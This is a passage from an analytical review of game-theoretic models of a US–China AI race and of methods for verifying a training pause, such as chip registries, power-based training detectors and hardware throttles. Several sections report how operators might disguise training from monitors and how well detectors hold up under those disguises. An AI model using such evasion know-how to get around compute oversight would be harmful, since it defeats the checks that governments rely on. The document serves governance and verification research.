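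The amount of trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. If a country thinks the other will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so it should stop when q is above one ninth. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the country would need to think its rival was at least 50 percent likely to stop.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out how countries' beliefs determine which game they are playing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose a normal pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner gets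 A and the loser gets B, which is also positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so countries that put c above 2 are in a stag hunt. If the loser got 6 instead of 2, the gain would fall to 1. Narrowing the gap between what the winner and the loser get can therefore help cooperation as much as convincing governments that AI is more dangerous.

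In this model, both countries racing remains an equilibrium no matter how large the danger, because both face the full risk as soon as one accelerates, and the second adds none by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the second country's acceleration added risk.

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on this assumption, the United States and China should both prefer that nobody build it. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and rivals might go to war to prevent its completion. Even if neither happened, the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

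This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence to be both decisive and hard to control. It is a weaker reply to a government that trusts its own engineers and distrusts its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement with good verification lowered the chance of China building it below 10 percent, the United States would stop.

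### Why the threat to resume can hold a pause together

Countries in a real pause would choose every month whether to keep to it, and this repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two countries gets 3 per period from a joint pause, 5 while it secretly races alone, and 1 from a joint race. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which they pause until they discover a breach and then race forever.

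Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. If discovery takes k periods, a cheat gets 5 until then and 1 afterwards. As an average over all periods, weighted by δ, the pause is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k, which gives δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

For the pause to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 if detecting a violation takes one period and 0.84 if it takes four. If a period is a month, a government with a discount factor of 0.84 values a benefit a year away at only an eighth of the same benefit today. Few governments are that impatient, so with these payoffs a pause could survive fairly slow detection.

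The threat of punishment works only if there is a later period in which to carry it out. If both sides know which period is the last, each will cheat in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they will also cheat in the period before, and so on back to the first.

The prospect of a decisive victory causes the same problem even without a fixed end date. Suppose a country that cheats has probability q of winning permanently before it is discovered, and then gets 5 in every later period. The pause then holds only if (1 − q)δ^k ≥ 0.5, so it fails whenever q is above one half, however patient the countries are. If permanent victory is worth 20 per period, even perfectly patient countries will cheat once q exceeds about 11 percent. Only the fear of losing control of the winning system counteracts this incentive, because it lowers the value of victory.

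Abraham and colleagues build this into a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ends the game. Until then, countries earn ordinary returns from AI. With the numbers above and a danger cost of 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 if AGI arrives. If countries choose one pace and keep to it, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the joint normal pace is stable when a country earns at least 0.11 more per round under it than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the country must earn at least 1 more. An agreement therefore gets harder to keep as AGI seems closer, which is also when governments are most likely to want one.

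The slower pace may not earn more, given how much companies spend to go faster. If AGI is far enough away, a grim trigger requires only that both sides earn more in the meantime by keeping a normal pace than by racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) treats the American-Chinese race as a series of games and concludes that risks which accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

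### Rivals, information and the size of the lead

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger in the model, because a team that knows its rivals are close behind has a reason to cut precautions it might otherwise have kept.

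This does not mean that inspections would backfire, because the teams in the model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. Knowing how advanced a rival is can encourage a race, while knowing that it has stopped can make it safe to stop too. An inspection system for a pause would be safest if it showed whether rivals had stopped and revealed as little as possible about how advanced they were.

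*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier point about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers or limits on resources could sometimes help. A pause might therefore be easier to keep if governments first reduced the number of companies, although that would concentrate power in the ones that remained.

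In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each country's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The team measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster and pausing carries none. Applying their formulas to two equally advanced countries gives the thresholds below. An advantage of 1 means that the loser gets nothing.

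| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about who would win | A pause becomes stable above | Each stops even if the other races above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold both countries race, and above the upper one both stop. In between they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Uncertainty helps because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide the result.

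A large lead produces a different situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose uncertainty is low, the leader's advantage is 1, and it would win 88 percent of the time at equal effort. The leader should then stop unconditionally once the cost passes about 1.4, but the laggard, which has less to lose by gambling, should keep racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops alone and its rival uses the time to catch up, which is what American critics of a pause fear.

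The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk from racing. If that risk were 5 percent, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also understates what countries would give up by pausing, because it assumes that one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence even if both pause. Under an indefinite moratorium, no country would get one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model pacing as well as stopping. Two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full racing speed. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, with a chance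 per unit of time called the hazard.

The firms race if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the safe pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping to the safe pace. But in one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had not slowed. Even that small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

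Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because firms give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. But Fudenberg and Koh hold the speed of safety research fixed, so the model leaves out the possibility that companies would move people and chips into safety work during a pause.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them. With the same numbers (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9), pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, but 0.417 if it never does, so the agreement fails once the delay is long enough to make cheating worth more than pacing. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. If the hazard is high enough, firms keep to the safe pace however long the delay.

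Faster detection can sometimes make a joint stop harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart after stopping, where each fears that the other may be irrational and never stop. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. The two can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive. If the delay is somewhat shorter, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6. In this example, faster news does harm only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against inspections between governments that put that chance even a little higher.

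### Resuming, sanctions and sabotage

Resuming training is the simplest penalty for a violation, since a country needs nobody's permission to do it. But it also brings back the danger that both sides wanted to avoid, so a country that greatly fears that danger might not carry out the threat. The penalty also comes only after the violation is detected, when the violator may already have gained a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races undetected for six months while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Under a complete pause, the lead would be worth six months, which would close most or all of the gap for a Chinese developer that began six to nine months behind.

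The threat also requires the ability to restart, and a country that had dismissed its researchers or dismantled its clusters could not restart quickly. Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain that preserves the threat, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume the race. It might be unable to do so if it had accepted money instead and fallen further behind. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small, plausibly because a distant laggard has no serious threat to make and a close one would rather try to win.

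Sanctions increase the penalty for getting caught. In the repeated game above, when discovery takes four periods, a sanction that reduces the cheat's payoff by 1 in every period after discovery lowers the necessary discount factor from 0.84 to about 0.80. A sanction of 4 lowers it to 0.71. But trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a government that expects to win permanently before sanctions begin has little reason to fear them.

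Denying chips is more useful against such a government because it reduces the chance of winning as well as the payoff. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips and on the equipment and materials for making them. They would also offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure, which a country would lose if expelled. A country's existing chips would keep working, so the penalty would take effect slowly against one with a large stock. Denying chips would also be much harder to use against the United States, because China controls no supplier comparable to Nvidia.

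In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project has outlined a similar idea. If the threat is credible, it addresses the weakness of the repeated game, because a country that cheats can no longer count on finishing first.

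The main objection is that such attacks could escalate. Katzke and Futerman, who wrote before the proposal appeared, treat them as one of the chief dangers of a race. A country that is falling behind might think it could keep a strike limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, but the country under attack might not see the strike as limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A public agreement on what would justify an attack might reduce this risk, but each side would still have to judge whether the other had done something that justified one.

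That judgement depends on detection. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, given its energy use, buildings, supply chains and staff. But a government cannot tell from seeing a data centre how close the models inside are to superintelligence, and it has to attack before they get there. Suppose a government considers a rival's victory and a major war equally bad, and thinks a successful strike has a 20 percent chance of starting a war. It would gain by striking if it thought the rival's chance of victory was above 20 percent. If its estimates were accurate, nearly four out of five strikes just above that threshold would hit a project that was not going to win.

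Better intelligence would reduce such mistakes, but spies who can see how far along a project is may also be able to steal its research. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival has more reason to attack if it cannot keep up by stealing the research. Good security might therefore make sabotage more likely.

### What the models leave out

When racing and stopping are both equilibria, the mathematics does not determine which one countries will choose. That may depend on diplomacy, habit or a recent accident. No one has measured the quantities that determine which game the countries are in. Surveys give some idea of how likely AI researchers think a disaster is, but not of how the American or Chinese leadership would weigh a disaster against losing the race.

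The two leaderships may also disagree about the danger. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, a country that accelerates alone gains 2. If China put the danger at 3 and the United States put it at 1, the United States would race. China would expect this and race too, despite preferring a joint pause. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, so their model cannot show how one government might persuade a more sceptical one.

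Most of these models have only two players, and those about countries treat each country as a single decision-maker that directs its companies. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more countries, and note that American presidential elections every four years favour short-term decisions. In the repeated game with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, a leader who cared only about results while in office would gain by cheating if they had less than a 50% chance of still being in office when the breach was discovered.

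## How compliance could be checked

A government that joined a pause would want to know where the world's AI chips are, whether anyone has kept a large cluster undeclared, what the declared chips are doing, and whether banned research is continuing elsewhere. The methods for finding out are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 measures on a scale from ready for use to speculative. Regulators could already inspect data centres, meter their electricity and control chip exports. A chip registry needs engineering work but no new science. Meters and off-switches inside the chips still need years of research, although they are among the measures a treaty between rivals would need most.

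### Finding and counting the chips

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number at the factory and record each sale, each move and its destruction. Only a few companies make such chips, so registration could start with them. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

The chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to see how many chips can be traced with public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for,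 ten times as many as the 35-day run described earlier would use. They treat the million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, since the missing chips are unlikely to be all in one place. Governments could reduce the number unaccounted for by ordering owners to declare their chips and comparing the declarations with sales records.

A registry shows where a chip is supposed to be. A server at a known location could check where it really is by sending it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. A slow connection makes a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers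 would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The simplest version would need only software on recent chips. Barnett and colleagues give tracking through secure hardware their lowest rating, which means it doesn't yet have even a working prototype. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, and inspectors would have to look for any chip that stopped replying.

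Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre. Ansari considers periodic inspections ready for use, as do Barnett and colleagues, and inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, a random check of n serial numbers finds at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 1 percent are missing, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of noticing. But if someone had removed 16 chips from a hall of 100,000, inspectors would need to check about 17,000 for the same confidence. The MIRI treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so sampling alone would be a slow way to enforce that limit.

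### Looking for undeclared clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden clusters the weakest point in any system of checks, because every method other than searching for them starts from chips that inspectors already know about. A search from outside relies mainly on detecting heat and electricity use. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. The computers could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where such equipment would look odd. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

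Smaller clusters look more ordinary. The last two columns of the table show what a cluster of each size could do, assuming the same speed per chip as in the 35-day example.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to finish the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large water chillers | 3 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 9.5 years |
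| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 95 years |

How much a hidden cluster matters therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit. If countries banned only runs as large as the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP example, a cluster just too small for satellites to find reliably would need about a year to break the rule. The same cluster could pass the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. The search also gets harder as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about four times as much compute after three years.

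Little evidence supports the 10-megawatt figure. Most of it comes from one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

Electricity records could also help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all, along with the smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines that have similar loads. This would be much harder at 0.1 megawatts, where there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of other customers that use about as much power. Unlike satellite searches, which can be done without a country's consent, this method requires help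 from the country's utilities.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could fully rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect a cluster at the upper end, with the 100,000 chips that the example run needs, to be difficult to conceal.

Governments would then have to rely on reports from the people who buy the chips, wire the building and run the machines, any of whom might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments could copy the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Such a programme needs no new technology, but nobody can predict how well it would work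 against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

### Telling training from inference

The MIRI treaty would ban most training but let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from running a model, which is called inference. The two leave different physical traces. During training, a chip's power dips briefly whenever it updates the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't include. When a large cluster trains a model, its chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate.

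In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether a classifier could still recognise training when the operator disguised it. Researchers have since published four such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained their classifier to recognise them. The readings reveal nothing about the model's parameters or training data. However, the operator's own software reports them, so they would be of little use in a treaty unless secure hardware protected them from tampering.

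Inspectors can avoid that problem by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 1,610 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise the workload.

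Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Their program follows the rhythm of training as it drifts over time. They had no measurements from a real data centre and tested the program on simulated ones.

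| Study | Where the sensor is | Undisguised training caught | Caught under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 99% | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On the chip's power cable | 100% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | On the chip's power cable | 100% | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At the building's power supply (simulated) | At least 96% | 27% in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

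The studies used different disguises and watched for different lengths of time, so the table is not a ranking. Kimpson's near-perfect result comes from one chip running a very small model, and nobody adapted a disguise to defeat that detector. The result also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, which would at least alert inspectors to their mistake. If an operator interfered with the recording, the monitor could miss training without warning. Inspectors can test a monitor by showing it known training work, but this exposes only some of the faulty monitors.

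False alarms would be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 of them an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, or start with the building's meter and examine individual chips only if its readings looked suspicious.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The one that worked best against the building's meter needed 93 to 267 percent more compute in small experiments. If the same held for a large model, the 35-day run would take 68 to 128 days, giving inspectors longer to notice it. This is the best argument for power meters, since a check that misses some training can still deter a company if hiding it takes enough extra time and compute. However, the building's meter detects a regular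 rhythm in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle would also set it off.

If an agreement allows small training runs, inspectors need to know how large each run was as well as whether training took place. Under one proposal, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used between saves. The inspectors choose an interval at random, repeat that part of the training on a computer they trust, and check whether they get the same parameters. Ansari thinks the method still needs research, since nobody has shown that it is secure or that it works on frontier runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine it with power readings to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done.

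The accounts would have to be very precise. At the speed used above, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If 1 percent of those operations went unexplained, they would add up in 29 days to the amount at which the MIRI treaty bans training.

### Limits built into the hardware

Some researchers would rather make chips incapable of forbidden work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits inside the chips with registries, identity checks on buyers, and controls on production and export. Much of it depends on licences that allow each chip a set number of calculations. Only a regulator could renew a licence, using a cryptographic signature, and without renewal the chip would slow down drastically or stop. Governments could then begin a pause by withholding renewals,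 without sending inspectors to every site.

The circuits would be small. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has thousands of separate locks, each made of about 40,000 transistors and able to disable a different part of the chip. Ten thousand locks would take up 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But nobody has built such a chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips had the locks, so a pause that began in 2027 could not use them at first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that its experts could not agree on whether hardware checks between states would work at all. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

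Another proposal would let chips exchange data at full speed within a small approved group but slow their links to chips outside it. If two groups trained a trillion-parameter model together over a single link of one gigabyte per second, sending two bytes for every parameter would take more than half an hour. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results about once a second. Chips with such limits do not exist yet, though regulators could restrict the cables and switches in a data centre sooner. Newer training methods could make either kind of limit less effective because they need much less communication. Start-ups have already used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

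A throttle would slow a chip without switching it off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University simulated throttles that restrict how a chip fetches data from its fast internal memory. Cutting that memory to one eighth made the chip 80 percent slower at reading a user's prompt but barely affected how fast it wrote the answer. Making the memory eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing instead, so a useful throttle would need both controls. Each would add only about 10,000 one-bit storage cells to the chip. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

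Ma and Forzani designed the throttle to restrain a misbehaving AI model, and they simulated only inference, on an older chip, the A100. If training slowed by the same 80 percent, the 35-day run would take 175 days. The throttle would therefore suit slowing training better than pausing it, but someone would first have to show that it works for training.

Any device of this kind would be held by the party it was meant to restrain. Ansari thinks it need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering would cost companies more than complying and tampering by a government would leave traces that inspectors could find. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a hidden flaw planted by a government at the factory, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

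The politics may be harder than the engineering. Few countries would buy chips that the United States could switch off, so some researchers suggest that several governments should hold the keys jointly. Nobody has worked out the details, and choosing a voting rule is difficult. If every government had to approve each licence, any one of them could shut down everyone else's chips, but if a shutdown required unanimity, the violator could veto it. A majority vote avoids both problems, though the United States and China would each have to accept that the others could outvote it.

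### Research that needs few chips

A treaty that restricted research would be harder to check than one that restricted only training, because much AI research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI treaty would let anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them, and Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find all clusters that small.

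Scher lists 28 measures that might help. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, 12 for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. They include interviews, search warrants and software that monitors researchers' computers. Lie detectors are also on the list, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening staff.

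To detect secret projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Declared companies could have an AI system read all their code and report only possible violations, so they would not have to show everything to foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still need to be sure that all the code went through the system and that nobody had fooled it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but admits that this is speculative.

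Large clusters offer another chance to catch forbidden work. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers with a promising method eventually have to try it on more chips. If inspectors monitored most large clusters, they could read the code of each training run and look for new methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries but would have trouble using them.

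This works only if the laboratory has no large cluster of its own. With a secret data centre, it could test ideas and train models without anyone reading the code, or run AI systems that did the research. At present a secret project needs skilled people, and Scher estimates that only tens of thousands in the world have the relevant skills, so governments could keep track of many of them. Once AI systems can do the work, a project would need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model, and even perfect monitoring of every declared chip could miss it. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem in verifying research limits, and that they matter most if AI systems become good at AI research before countries reach an agreement.

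Scher thinks there is little risk of governments abusing whistleblower programmes, but that some of the other measures would need extremely careful safeguards.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector with enough access to confirm that a company is obeying the rules may also learn enough to copy its work. The joint American and Chinese inspections in the MIRI treaty would carry this risk for both countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even the location and size of a country's clusters can reveal strategic information.

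Sensors can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to work out a model's structure and some of its parameters. One remedy is to take measurements less often. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was almost as accurate when they kept only one in every 256 samples, and the building's meter that Kimpson and colleagues studied needs to take only two readings a second. Countries could agree to use sensors too slow to pick up much beyond what is needed to check compliance.

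Recent chips also offer confidential computing, a protected mode in which even the machine's owner cannot read the data being processed. A company could supply its model, inspectors could supply a test, and both would see only the result. This already works for some purposes. However, the Board doubts that the protection would withstand every state's intelligence service, and the versions Ansari reviewed could not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training runs.

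A third approach would keep the evidence with the company until the inspectors asked for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would turn all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the company stored the traffic.

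Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would, without showing the data to the inspectors, check it against the work the company had declared. With 3,200 random checks, the inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in a thousand. Optical splitters would let the company see everything the device sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor the other supplied.

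The design is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building through the cables. It would not stop a company from secretly training a model inside, and inspectors would still have to check for other connections. The secure facility would also need to reproduce the company's computations closely, which is difficult because AI models can give slightly different results when run twice. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

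The Board suggests that the secure facility be a neutral data centre that the rival countries would build and guard together. They could also use it to run safety tests on models that neither side would hand over. They would have to agree on who supplied the chips, since a flaw planted in them would expose every user's secrets.

Each of these methods tells inspectors less than open access would, so they would need several at once. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three of these each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violator would escape all three about 6 percent of the time. But the failures would probably be related, because a state willing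 to tamper with sensors would also watch its engineers closely. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

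## How long a limit on training would hold

Even if inspectors could find every large cluster, they would have to look for smaller and smaller ones as algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and training data, reduced the compute a model needs. At the threefold yearly rate that the MIRI treaty's drafters assumed, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Satellites would be much less likely to find the smaller site.

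### How fast the compute requirement falls

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln M / ln r years to fall by a factor of M. The trillion-parameter run worked out earlier takes 120 times the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, someone could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 4.4 years. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so after 2.1 years.

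Nobody knows the rate well. The figure of three comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied the pretraining of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho now guesses ten, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between two and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

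| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Time for a hundredfold fall | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6× | – | 9.8 years | Better methods, with data and model size held fixed |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.2 years | Pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 years | Scores combined from many tests |
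| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 years | All training, including post-training |
| Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 years | Catching up with existing models |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and recorded the least compute used to reach each of several test scores, then drew a line through the successive records for each score. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as proof that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, the average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold.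 The critic's own forecast for the following year still implied a 13-fold fall.

Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities while using 3 percent of the training compute. The high estimates therefore apply to how soon someone could copy an existing model with little compute. They probably overstate how soon someone could reach a dangerous capability that no model yet has, since there would be no stronger model to learn from. A pause that began before anyone had built a dangerous model would therefore hold longer than one that began afterwards.

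### What a pause would do to the rate

All these estimates come from years in which companies were adding chips and researchers as fast as they could. A pause would change both.

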